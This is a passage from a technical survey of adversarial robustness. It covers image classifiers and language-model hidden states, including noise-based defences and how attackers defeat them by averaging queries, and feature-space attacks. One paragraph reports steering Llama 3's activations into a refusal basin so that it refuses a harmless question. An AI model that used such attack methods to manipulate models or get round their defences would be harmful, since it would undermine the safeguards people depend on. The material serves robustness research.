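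A network described by few numbers can't fit the training data by memorizing it. If the compressed network has q numbers with r possible values each, and there are m training images, then with high probability

$$\text{test error} \le \hat L_\gamma + O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{q\log r}{m}}\right).$$

Here L̂_γ is the share of training images that the original network misclassifies, or classifies correctly but with a score gap of at most γ.

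The new bound is many orders of magnitude smaller than the best earlier one, which multiplies the layers' spectral norms and came to about 10¹⁵ for this network. At layer 12, it replaces 2.4 million weights with about 23,000 effective parameters. But at layer 6 it needs 3.5 million effective parameters, almost six times the number of weights in the layer. With 50,000 training images, that layer alone puts the bound far above 100%, even ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound also applies to the compressed network, not the original.

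Larger cushions do roughly correspond to better generalization. Arora and colleagues trained one AlexNet, an older image classifier, on correct labels and another on shuffled labels. Both fit their training data perfectly, but the one trained on correct labels had larger cushions. Morwani, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks*, used a similar measure in a competition to predict networks' test error from their weights and training data. The noise measure scored 6.5 on the final tasks, against 2.5 for the all-layer margin, but it scored only 0.7 on one of those tasks, and the all-layer margin did better on the public tasks.

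### Adversarial perturbations grow

In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* (2017), Liao, Liang and colleagues measured the same kind of relative error for adversarial images in Inception-v3. The adversarial perturbation grew from layer to layer and became much larger than the one caused by Gaussian noise. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) reports similar growth and shows feature maps from the middle of a ResNet-50 in which adversarial images activate regions with no relevant content.

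Some growth is unavoidable if the attack succeeds, since a small change to the pixels has to become a large change in the scores. More surprising is how little the size of the pixel change matters. Liao and colleagues trained a network to remove the perturbation from attacked images. At an L-infinity radius of 16/255, it cut the average pixel error from 0.044 to 0.016, but the classifier's accuracy went from 14.4% to 13.8%. When they trained the denoiser to restore the classifier's scores instead of the pixels, accuracy rose to 69.2%, although the denoised images were farther from the originals than the attacked ones had been. (The attacks ignored the denoiser, so 69.2% overstates the robustness of the combined system.)

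Random and worst-case perturbations can behave this differently in the same layer. A linear layer multiplies the relative size of the worst-case perturbation by

$$\frac{\|A\|\,\|z\|}{\|Az\|},$$

which is never less than 1, because ‖Az‖ is at most ‖A‖‖z‖. So a linear layer can shrink random noise relative to the signal, but it can't shrink the worst-case perturbation. Take A = diag(10, 0.1) again. If the signal is (1, 0), the layer multiplies the relative size of random noise by 0.71 and that of the worst-case perturbation by 1. If the signal is (0, 1), the factors are 71 and 100.

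### A flat boundary in many dimensions

As we saw with linear scores, a random perturbation in d dimensions has only about 1/√d of its length in any given direction. If a head's decision boundary is flat and lies at a distance r from the current hidden state, random noise therefore has to be about r√d long to reach it. More precisely, Gaussian noise of typical length t crosses the boundary with probability

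$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt d}{t}\right).$$

For r = 1 and d = 4,096, the width of many 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models, √d is 64.

| Typical length of the noise | Chance that it crosses the boundary |
|---|---|
| 16 | 0.003% |
| 32 | 2.3% |
| 64 | 16% |
| 128 | 31% |

Random noise 16 times the length of the worst-case perturbation is almost always harmless here. High dimension is enough to cause this, even if the hidden state is not especially robust.

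*Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) derives this √d scaling for linear classifiers, and *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) shows that it also holds for curved boundaries if the curvature is small enough. The 2016 paper also covers an intermediate case, in which an attacker can choose the worst direction but only within a random m-dimensional subspace. The required length is then about r√(d/m). With m = 64 and d = 4,096, this is 8r, compared with 64r for random noise, so an attacker with access to under 2% of the dimensions can remove most of the protection.

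### Noise as a defence without a certificate

Several defences add noise to hidden layers without deriving a certificate from it. *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Nguyen, Lao and colleagues, 2023) describes one for use against attackers who can send images to a model and see its outputs, but not its weights. Such an attacker typically tries a small random change to the image and keeps it if the score moves in the desired direction. The defence adds fresh noise at every query, which makes comparisons between scores unreliable.

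Let the attacker's changes have standard deviation σ_u per pixel value and the hidden noise σ_δ per feature. The noise moves the difference between two queries by an amount that is typically s times as large as the real change, where

$$s = \sqrt2\;\frac{\sigma_\delta}{\sigma_u}\;\frac{\text{slope of the score with respect to the features}}{\text{slope of the score with respect to the image}}.$$

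If the network is nearly linear over these distances, the attacker makes the wrong choice with probability arctan(s)/π, where s is the ratio of the noise to the real change. This probability is 25% when the two are equally large and approaches 50% as the noise grows. The slopes differ between layers, so adding noise works better in some layers than in others.

An attacker can respond by sending each image several times and averaging the outputs. The table shows the accuracy of a VGG-19 on CIFAR-10 after 10,000 queries. The noise levels lower clean accuracy by less than two percentage points.

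| Attack | Image noise | Image noise, attacker averages 10 queries | Hidden noise | Hidden noise, attacker averages 10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 27.1% | 3.2% | 58.4% | 23.1% |
| SignHunt | 21.8% | 7.6% | 42.4% | 17.0% |
| NES | 58.0% | 78.8% | 77.9% | 86.0% |

Without a defence, the Square attack reduces accuracy to 0.1%. Hidden noise protects better than image noise throughout this table, but averaging removes more than half of hidden noise's benefit against the two strongest attacks. Averaging makes NES less effective, because NES can then make only a tenth as many updates with the same number of queries.

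This defence hides adversarial examples without removing them. Nguyen and colleagues assume that the noise leaves the network's average output unchanged, which implies that every adversarial example for the original network still works on the defended one. An attacker who has the weights can switch the noise off and search as usual.

*Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (Dziedzic and Krishnan, 2020) compared many defences that disturb the image, the features or the weights. Against attackers who ignored the defence and looked for the nearest adversarial image, disturbing the image restored accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to about 85%. The nearest adversarial images lie just across the decision boundary, so almost any disturbance can push them back. The attacker can prevent this by moving the image a little farther past the boundary. One defence that compresses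 images had up to 50% accuracy against attackers who ignored it, but 0% against attackers who took it into account.

Dziedzic and Krishnan conclude that perturbation-based defences offer almost no robustness to adaptive attackers unless the network was trained with the perturbations. The best results came from adding noise before every convolutional layer during both training and use, combined with adversarial training. Even then, it is unclear how much of the robustness is real. Attacking a noise-trained network with gradients averaged over ten draws of the noise lowered its accuracy by about 10%, and further draws had little additional effect. They take this as a sign that the noise still hides gradients useful to an attacker. Randomized smoothing avoids this doubt because its guarantee doesn't depend on how effective known attacks are.

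### Plateaus in language models

Language models also tolerate disturbances. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) map where that tolerance ends in the residual stream, the vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. They take the vectors A and B that two prompts produce at the last position after the first layer, replace A with A + α(B − A), and measure how much the final layer's output changes as α goes from 0 to 1.

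For two prompts that call for different next words, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" as the last word, the output hardly changes at first, then jumps, then hardly changes again. Janiak and colleagues interpret the flat parts as two stable regions with a boundary between them. For prompts with similar meanings, the output changes at a nearly constant rate, which they interpret as a single region.

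A repeat of the experiment used 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, with OLMo and Qwen2 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Untrained models showed almost no jump. The jump became sharper with training and model size, and the sharpening levelled off earlier in a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

These regions appear to be much larger than linear regions, within which no unit switches on or off. On the way from one prompt to another, the output usually jumps once, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last layer alone change sign. A verifier may therefore have to split many units inside a region where the output barely changes. The evidence on size is indirect, however. Janiak and colleagues saw no similar pattern in Gemma, though later work found plateaus in Gemma 2.

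The flat parts depend on the starting point, so high dimension alone does not explain them. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found flatter plateaus around real hidden states than around random vectors with the same mean and covariance. The direction of the perturbation also matters. Starting from a real state, which has a length of about 56, the output changed fastest at an average perturbation length of 20.6 towards another real state, compared with 26.2 towards a random vector.

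Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, found that later layers pull nearby states together around each real state and push them apart between real states. The height of the barrier this creates between two states distinguished pairs of real states from pairs of synthetic ones almost perfectly. Synthetic states came to behave like real ones as they passed through more layers, which suggests that the layers correct errors.

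But the real state that a network corrects towards can be the wrong one. Finlayson and colleagues took the hidden state at the first token of Llama 3 8B Instruct's answer to "Why is the sky blue?" and moved it along a direction associated with refusal until it lay in the neighbouring refusal basin. The model then refused to answer, and the states at later tokens stayed in that basin without further intervention.

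### Feature-specific error correction

One explanation for plateaus is superposition, in which models represent more features than they have dimensions. The directions for different features then overlap slightly, so each active feature adds a little interference to others. The model has to suppress this interference while still responding to features that are really present. It should therefore be more sensitive to a change along one feature direction than to an equally large change spread over several.

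Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in Gemma 2 9B. They rotate the hidden state a after layer 2 towards a direction d while keeping its length constant:

$$a(\alpha) = \cos(\alpha)\, a + \sin(\alpha)\,\|a\|\,\frac{d_\perp}{\|d_\perp\|},$$

where d_⊥ is the part of d perpendicular to a. They measure how far the second-to-last layer's output moves, taking the median over 30 short texts. The plateau-breaking angle is the smallest α at which this distance exceeds a threshold. For each pair of directions, the threshold is half of the smaller of the two maximum distances.

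Let α₁ and α₂ be the plateau-breaking angles for two perpendicular directions, and let φ set the mixture, from all of the first at 0° to all of the second at 90°. They fit an exponent p to

$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\,\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

If p is 2, the edge of the plateau is an ellipse, and the two directions are no more special than mixtures of them. If p is greater than 2, a perturbation that mixes the two directions has to be larger to leave the plateau.

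| Directions | How they were obtained | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | Average difference between prompts that differ in one concept, such as gender | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| Sparse autoencoder | The most active features of a trained autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| MELBO | A search for directions with a large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Random differences | Average difference between unrelated texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
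| Principal components | Directions in which hidden states vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random | Uniformly random | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The result for contrastive directions held in five other models. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions and fell towards 2 as the direction rotated away from them. The values measured in language models may therefore be too low, because the candidate directions only approximate the true ones.

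The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, an even mixture has to be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure perturbation, which is only 1.05 for p = 2.3. If the same formula held for a perturbation spread evenly over 1,000 such features, the factor would be about 1.6. Sensitivity can vary much more between individual directions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention a factor of up to about 70, measured by the effect on next-token probabilities.

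They also acknowledge that plateaus could instead come from a general mechanism that returns hidden states to the region where real ones lie, without treating individual features specially. A high p isn't enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary experiments a search for directions with a high p found some that didn't otherwise behave like features.

### From plateaus to worst-case radii

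A plateau measured along one direction gives only an upper bound on the feature-space radius. If the answer has changed by the time the hidden state has turned by an angle α, the radius is at most 2‖a‖sin(α/2), which is about half the state's length when α is 30°. Even if the answer stays the same along that direction, the boundary may be much closer in another. The edge of a plateau is also not quite a decision boundary, because these experiments mostly measure distances in the final layers, and when two next tokens are nearly tied, a tiny movement inside the plateau can change which one ranks first.

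Testing many random directions gives only a weak lower bound on the distance to the decision boundary. Suppose we add 1,000 Gaussian perturbations with a typical length of 10 to a hidden state with 4,096 entries, and the answer never changes. We can then be 95% confident that the chance of a change is below 0.3%. If the boundary is flat, this means it is at least 2.75 × 10/64 ≈ 0.43 away. A million trials without a change would raise this bound only to about 0.71.

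If the boundary isn't flat, the test gives no lower bound, because a thin region where the head gives wrong answers could come arbitrarily close to the hidden state, and random noise would almost never land in it. Randomized smoothing gives the same 0.43 for a boundary of any shape, but only for the majority vote over noisy copies, not for the original head.

To draw conclusions about input changes, we would also need to know which way they move the hidden state, and the direction isn't random. Adversarial images cause shifts that grow through the layers. A new prompt moves the hidden state towards one produced by another real input, and GPT-2's plateaus ended sooner in directions of that kind.

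## Defining adversarial examples by input distance or by feature distance

The standard definition of an adversarial example limits how far the input moves and doesn't refer to the features. Some researchers measure closeness between feature vectors instead, and others look for pairs of images that are far apart as inputs but close at a hidden layer. How much a robust head helps depends on which definition we use.

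### Four cases

Two inputs can be near or far apart, and so can their feature vectors at a hidden layer. We can't tell from these distances alone whether the network has failed, because that also depends on whether the two inputs should get the same answer.

| Inputs | Feature vectors | Harmless if | A failure if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Near | Both get the same, correct answer | The head is so fragile that even this small shift changes its answer |
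| Near | Far | The head gives the same answer anyway | The inputs look alike but get different answers (the usual adversarial example) |
| Far | Near | They show the same thing, such as a dog in two poses | They show different things but get the same answer, or they show the same thing but a fragile head gives different answers |
| Far | Far | They show different things | They show the same thing, such as a car before and after recolouring, but get different answers |

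The theorem that converts feature-space radii into input-space radii covers only nearby inputs. An upper bound on the encoder's Lipschitz constant ensures that nearby inputs get nearby features, but distant inputs can get nearby features too, because the bound limits how much the encoder stretches distances but doesn't limit how much it shrinks them. For example, an encoder that maps every image to the same vector satisfies any such bound, since its Lipschitz constant is 0.

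### Giving one image the features of another

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, constructed images that look like one photograph but have nearly the same features as another. They start from a source image I_s, choose an unrelated guide image I_g, and look for the image I that solves

$$\min_I \; \|h(I) - h(I_g)\|^2 \quad \text{such that} \quad \|I - I_s\|_\infty < \delta.$$

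δ is usually set to 10 on the 0-to-255 scale, which leaves little or no visible trace. The objective doesn't use class labels. But in tests on 100 random source-guide pairs with CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, the altered image never got the source's label and got the guide's label 95% of the time. That rate was 97% to 100% on other networks.

The table shows how far the altered image's features were from the guide's, as a fraction of the original distance between source and guide.

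| δ | Second convolutional layer | Last hidden layer | Last hidden layer, random orthogonal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 15 | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Suppose the source and guide features are 100 apart. At δ = 10, the altered image's features are typically about 12 from the guide's, so they are at least 88 from the source's. If the head gives the same answer everywhere within that distance of the guide's features, it gives the altered image the guide's class. A head that is more robust around the guide's features therefore makes this attack more reliable. The weakness is in the encoder, where a tiny pixel change can move the features almost all the way to another image's.

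The altered images' features also look ordinary. On CaffeNet, 71% of the altered images had features with the same three nearest neighbours as the guide's. A monitor for unusual feature values, like the one Cheng and colleagues need for their car network, would therefore probably miss such an image. The last column of the table suggests that the architecture contributes to the problem, since the attack works about as well at that layer before any training. For some handwritten digits and low-resolution images, however, Sabour and colleagues had to allow changes so large that traces of the guide became visible.

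Each of these images belongs in two rows of the table of cases. It is close to its source in input distance but far from it in feature distance, and the reverse is true for its guide.

### Excessive invariance

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, study the second of these comparisons. Let o(x) be the label that an oracle, such as a human judge, gives to x. An invariance-based adversarial example x* satisfies

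$$o(x^*) \ne o(x) \quad \text{but} \quad G(x^*) = G(x),$$

where G can be the network up to some layer, its class scores, or its final answer. The correct label has changed and the network's output has not. If we don't limit the size of the change, the same image can be an ordinary adversarial example relative to one image and an invariance-based one relative to another.

Jacobsen and colleagues built an invertible network to construct such images exactly. It turns an image's pixel values into an equally long list of numbers, from which the image can be recomputed. The first 1,000 numbers are the ImageNet class scores, and the rest don't affect the classification. The network's error rate on ImageNet is 29.5%, close to VGG-19's 28.7%. Jacobsen and colleagues then combined the class scores of one image with the remaining numbers of another and ran the network backwards. The resulting picture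 looks like the second image but has exactly the first image's scores for all 1,000 classes. A gradient attack produced similar pictures for an ordinary ResNet-152, though it matched the scores only approximately.

An invertible encoder therefore doesn't prevent excessive invariance. It always gives different images different features, but the head can still discard the feature values that distinguish them.

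Jacobsen and colleagues blame cross-entropy, the usual training loss, because it rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using all the evidence. If a few features predict the label on the training data, using others barely lowers the loss. In a network trained this way, a second classifier that read only the numbers the original classifier ignored was more accurate than the original.

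Their remedy is to train the network against this second classifier. Let z_s be the class scores, z_n the ignored numbers, D the second classifier and CE the cross-entropy loss. The main part of the new objective is

$$\min_{\text{network}} \; \max_{D} \; \big[\, \text{CE}(z_s, y) - \text{CE}(D(z_n), y) \,\big].$$

D learns to predict the label from z_n, while the network learns to remove information about the label from z_n.

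They tested this on handwritten digits with an added clue. In one version, the position of a single pixel on the left border reveals the digit. In the other, each digit has its own type of background texture. The networks made almost no errors on the training images. The table shows their error rates after the researchers removed the pixel or paired the textures with digits at random.

| Network | Loss | Pixel removed | Textures shuffled |
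|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | Cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible | Cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible | New objective | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports improvements of up to about 38 percentage points, but that figure compares the new objective with a ResNet. On the same invertible network, the improvements are 22 and 14 points. An error rate of 35% after losing one pixel is still very poor for digits.

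The pixel experiment also shows that the two kinds of failure can have the same cause. Removing a single pixel is a small input change, but it changes most of the network's answers. The network is too sensitive to that pixel because it has learned to ignore the shape of the digit.

A certificate can make excessive invariance worse. Suppose the input is two numbers, x₁ and x₂, that always have the same sign in the training data, and the correct label is A when x₂ is positive and B otherwise. An encoder that keeps only x₁, with a head that outputs A when x₁ is positive and B otherwise, makes no mistakes on such data. At x = (2, 0.5), the feature-space radius is 2 and the encoder's Lipschitz constant is 1, so the certified radius is 2, but the correct label changes only 0.5 away. The certificate therefore guarantees the wrong label at (2, −0.1), which is well inside the certified ball. A larger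 certified radius is desirable only up to the distance at which the correct label changes.

### Near features with different answers

In *Adversarial attacks and defenses using feature-space stochasticity* (2023), Jumpei Ukita and Kenichi Ohki looked for misclassified images that are far from a correctly classified image in input space but close to it at a hidden layer. In an example from Ohki's neuroscience institute at the University of Tokyo (IRCN, 2023), two pictures look like birds to a person, but the network labels one a monkey. Ukita and Ohki chose a large input distance so that the attack would survive the common defence of adding noise to the image.

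This is the reverse of excessive invariance. The correct label stays the same but the head's prediction changes, although the features barely move. It is also the only kind of attack that robustness to feature changes rules out directly. If every attack must stay within a feature distance ε of h(x), and the head's feature-space radius at h(x) is larger than ε, no attack can succeed. We don't need a bound on the encoder, because the definition already limits the feature shift.

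Ukita and Ohki used random noise in the hidden layers instead of a certificate. They took the idea from the brain, where neurons in the retina and in later stages of processing respond differently each time an animal sees the same thing. On several image datasets, they generated adversarial images and added noise either to the input or to a hidden layer. Networks classified a far larger share of these images correctly with hidden-layer noise than with input noise.

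Distance may explain why noise corrects adversarial examples more often at the hidden layer than in the image. The adversarial image is far from the correctly classified one in pixel space, so modest image noise rarely covers the distance, whereas their hidden-layer features are close together. But noise can correct most runs only if the region of wrong answers around the adversarial features is also narrow, because with a flat boundary at least half of the noisy copies would stay on the wrong side.

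IRCN acknowledges that the defence currently works only on this kind of attack, and Ukita expects future attackers to look for ways around the noise. The institute wrongly presents the defence as the first to use random noise in a network's inner layers to improve resilience. Lecuyer and colleagues had certified networks with hidden-layer noise five years earlier.

In *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this defence alongside their own on CIFAR-10. Their method shifts the image by a few pixels in every direction, computes the features of each copy, shifts the features back into place and averages them. They ran the experiment with and without a limit on how much the feature-space attack could change the pixels.

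| Pixel change | No defence | Hidden-layer noise | Averaging over shifts | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | 1.7% | 8.1% | Not reported | 8.6% |
| Limited | 2.1% | 11.1% | 12.4% | Not reported |

Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so none of these defences restores useful accuracy. Lao and colleagues call their 12.4% "a reasonable level of robustness", which is too generous. They don't give the noise level or the limit on the pixel change, so it is hard to tell why hidden-layer noise did so much worse here than in the original experiments. The result is still a good reason not to rely on hidden-layer noise as a defence.

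### Using features to measure what people notice

Feature distance can also replace the pixel norm as the measure of how similar two images look. Pixel norms often measure this poorly. For example, if a CIFAR-10 image of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes is shifted by one pixel, every value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. The L2 length of the change is √3072, or about 55, which is almost 400 times the common certification radius of 36/255, but a person would see the same stripes.

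Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, would ideally allow an attacker to make any change that people can't perceive. No formula gives that set of changes, so they approximate it with LPIPS, a distance that Zhang and others introduced in 2018. LPIPS runs both images through a network and compares their features at several layers. At each position in a layer, it scales the list of features to length 1. The squared distance between the images is then

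$$d(x, x')^2 = \sum_{\text{layers}} \; \text{average over positions of } 2\,(1 - \cos\theta),$$

where θ is the angle between the two images' features at that position. Scaling all the features of a layer up or down has no effect on this distance. An image x′ is a perceptual adversarial example if d(x, x′) ≤ ε and the classifier's answer is wrong.

Laidlaw and colleagues checked the distance against human judgement by showing people two images in turn, for one second each, and asking whether they were the same. They tested seven kinds of attack at three strengths each. The average LPIPS distance, computed with AlexNet, had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of people who noticed a difference. This correlation is between averages for each attack, so the match for single images may be much weaker. Even distances from an untrained network matched human judgement better than the L2 norm did.

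They then trained classifiers on perceptual adversarial examples and tested them on attacks they hadn't trained against. The table shows accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. "All five" is the share of images classified correctly under every one of the L-infinity, L2, spatial, recolouring and JPEG attacks. Spatial attacks move pixels slightly. The last column shows accuracy under their strongest perceptual attack.

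| Training attack | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | Spatial | Recolouring | All five | Perceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Perceptual, own features | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% | 2.4% |
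| Perceptual, AlexNet features | 75.7% | 46.8% | 41.0% | 39.0% | 40.8% | 25.5% | 1.6% |

Training against L-infinity attacks gives little protection from spatial attacks, while perceptual training helps against both. But even after perceptual training, almost every image remains vulnerable to the perceptual attack itself.

### Limits for individual neurons

In *Bounded Adversarial Attack on Deep Content Features* (2022), Xu, Tao and Zhang limit the change in each neuron's value separately. Their first attempt used a fixed limit for every neuron and produced very noisy images. A change of 1 can matter a great deal when a neuron's value is 0 but hardly at all when it is 15.

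They therefore record each neuron's values over the training images and limit how far its rank among those values can move. If C is the share of training values below a given value, y is the neuron's original value and ε is the limit, the new value must lie between

$$C^{-1}\big(\max(C(y) - \varepsilon,\, 0)\big) \quad \text{and} \quad C^{-1}\big(\min(C(y) + \varepsilon,\, 1)\big).$$

Suppose the neuron's values follow a standard Gaussian distribution and ε is 0.1. A neuron at 0 can then move only between −0.25 and 0.25, while a neuron at 2 can fall as low as 1.16 or rise without limit. Rescaling a neuron's values doesn't change their ranks, so this definition doesn't depend on the units of the features.

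The choice of layer matters because a ReLU turns all negative values into zero, so a limit on its output would allow large changes to its input that keep the unit inactive. The limits also have to cover every path through the network. When Xu and colleagues limited the main branch of a residual block but not its skip connection, the images looked unnatural.

The attack can make large pixel changes that follow the shapes in the picture. In one example, the largest change was 58/255, more than seven times the usual L-infinity radius of 8/255. An ordinary attack at 16/255 left visible noise on the same picture. Across their experiments, Xu and colleagues report a 95% success rate with images that people couldn't easily tell from the originals in a short time. Existing adversarial training had little effect on the attack.

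### The problem of measuring a model with its own features

A feature distance depends on the network that computes the features. If that network is also the one being tested, training it can change the definition of robustness.

If we call an encoder robust whenever small input changes leave its features nearly unchanged, then an encoder that gives every image almost the same features counts as robust. FARE avoids this problem by comparing the new features with those of the original encoder. This collapse of features also hides errors under the perceptual definition. Suppose a network gives a bird and a monkey the same features and labels both "bird". The perceptual definition measures distance by those features, so it treats the monkey as a tiny change to the bird and counts the unchanged label as robustness.

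A model can also look robust by exaggerating small differences. The perceptual definition only considers images within a feature distance ε of the original, so it excludes almost every attack if almost every pixel change moves the features farther than ε. A network could achieve this with extra features that react strongly to any change but that the head ignores. Its answers would be as fragile as before, but hardly any attacks would count. Scaling each list of features to length 1 prevents a network from inflating distances by uniform rescaling, but not by adding such features.

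Laidlaw and colleagues trained classifiers using distances measured either with the classifier's own features or with a separate AlexNet. On ImageNet, the classifier that used its own features did best against the five other attacks, so it can't have gained its robustness just by manipulating its own distance. Training also discourages a complete collapse because the classifier has to tell classes apart. On CIFAR-10, the version with AlexNet features withstood all the non-perceptual attacks on 27.8% of images, compared with 21.9% for the version with its own features, but its clean accuracy was lower (71.6% compared with 82.4%). For the final tests, they measured perceptual distance with AlexNet in every case, so the circularity could have affected training but not the reported results.

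### The problem of using a separate network

A fixed reference network solves the circularity problem because the model under test can't change it. But the reference network has adversarial examples too. AlexNet, which Laidlaw and colleagues use to measure similarity, is one of the networks that Sabour and colleagues fooled. An imperceptible change can move AlexNet's features so far that the definition leaves out an attack no person would notice. An image can also end up close in features to one that looks completely different.

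Untrained features can also have this problem. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) describes work by Tatu and others, who could make any two images nearly identical under SIFT, a hand-designed method of describing images, by adding adversarial noise.

This objection has two good replies. First, LPIPS combines early and late layers, and early layers are harder to manipulate. With δ = 10, Sabour and colleagues removed 88% of the distance to the guide at CaffeNet's last hidden layer, but only 34% at the second convolutional layer. Second, the human study also included images that Laidlaw and colleagues had optimized against perceptual distance, and the correlation was still high. This is evidence that LPIPS works for the attacks and strengths they tested, but a stronger search could still find images on which it fails.

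The choice of reference network remains partly arbitrary. When Sabour and colleagues perturbed an image so that its features on one network resembled those of a second "guide" image, other networks misclassified it 54% of the time, but usually not as the guide's class. So two images with similar features on one network can have very different features on another.

Using a separate network also makes guarantees harder to obtain. To convert a radius in the tested model's feature space into one in the reference network's, we need to know how far the tested model's features can move when the reference network's features move by at most ε. If the reference network gives two images identical features and the tested model gives them different ones, no finite Lipschitz constant can bound the tested model's feature distance by the reference network's.

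Pixel norms don't have these problems. The pixel distance between two images is the same for every model, and training can't change it. But pixel norms match human judgement poorly in both directions, as the shifted stripes and the single border pixel show.

Robustness under one definition often doesn't carry over to another. In preliminary experiments, *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack* (2020) found that training against an attack on features reduced that attack's success by 27% and the success of a colour attack by 13%, but didn't help against pixel attacks. However, training against a different attack, which changes colour and texture, reduced the success of pixel attacks by 38%.

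The table compares the definitions. "Head certificate" means a proof that the head's answer stays the same within some feature-space radius.

| Definition of an adversarial example | What it measures | Who or what determines the metric | Which guarantees carry over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer within a pixel-norm ball | Change in pixel values | The researcher, identically for every model | A head certificate, if we also have a proven bound on the encoder |
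| Wrong answer within a feature ball of the tested model | Shift at one hidden layer | The tested model, through its training | A head certificate, directly, but only for this feature ball |
| Wrong answer within a perceptual distance, own features | Change in the direction of features at several layers | The tested model, through its training | A head certificate, if the head reads only the normalized features at one of those layers |
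| Wrong answer within a perceptual distance, separate network | Similarity according to a reference network | The researcher who chooses the reference | Neither pixel-norm nor head certificates in general |
| Wrong answer within limits on each neuron's rank | Change relative to the values seen in training images | The researcher who chooses the reference network, layer and images | Neither pixel-norm nor head certificates in general |
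| Same output for inputs with different correct labels | Information that the model ignores | A human judge, for the labels | None, and a stability certificate can guarantee the error |
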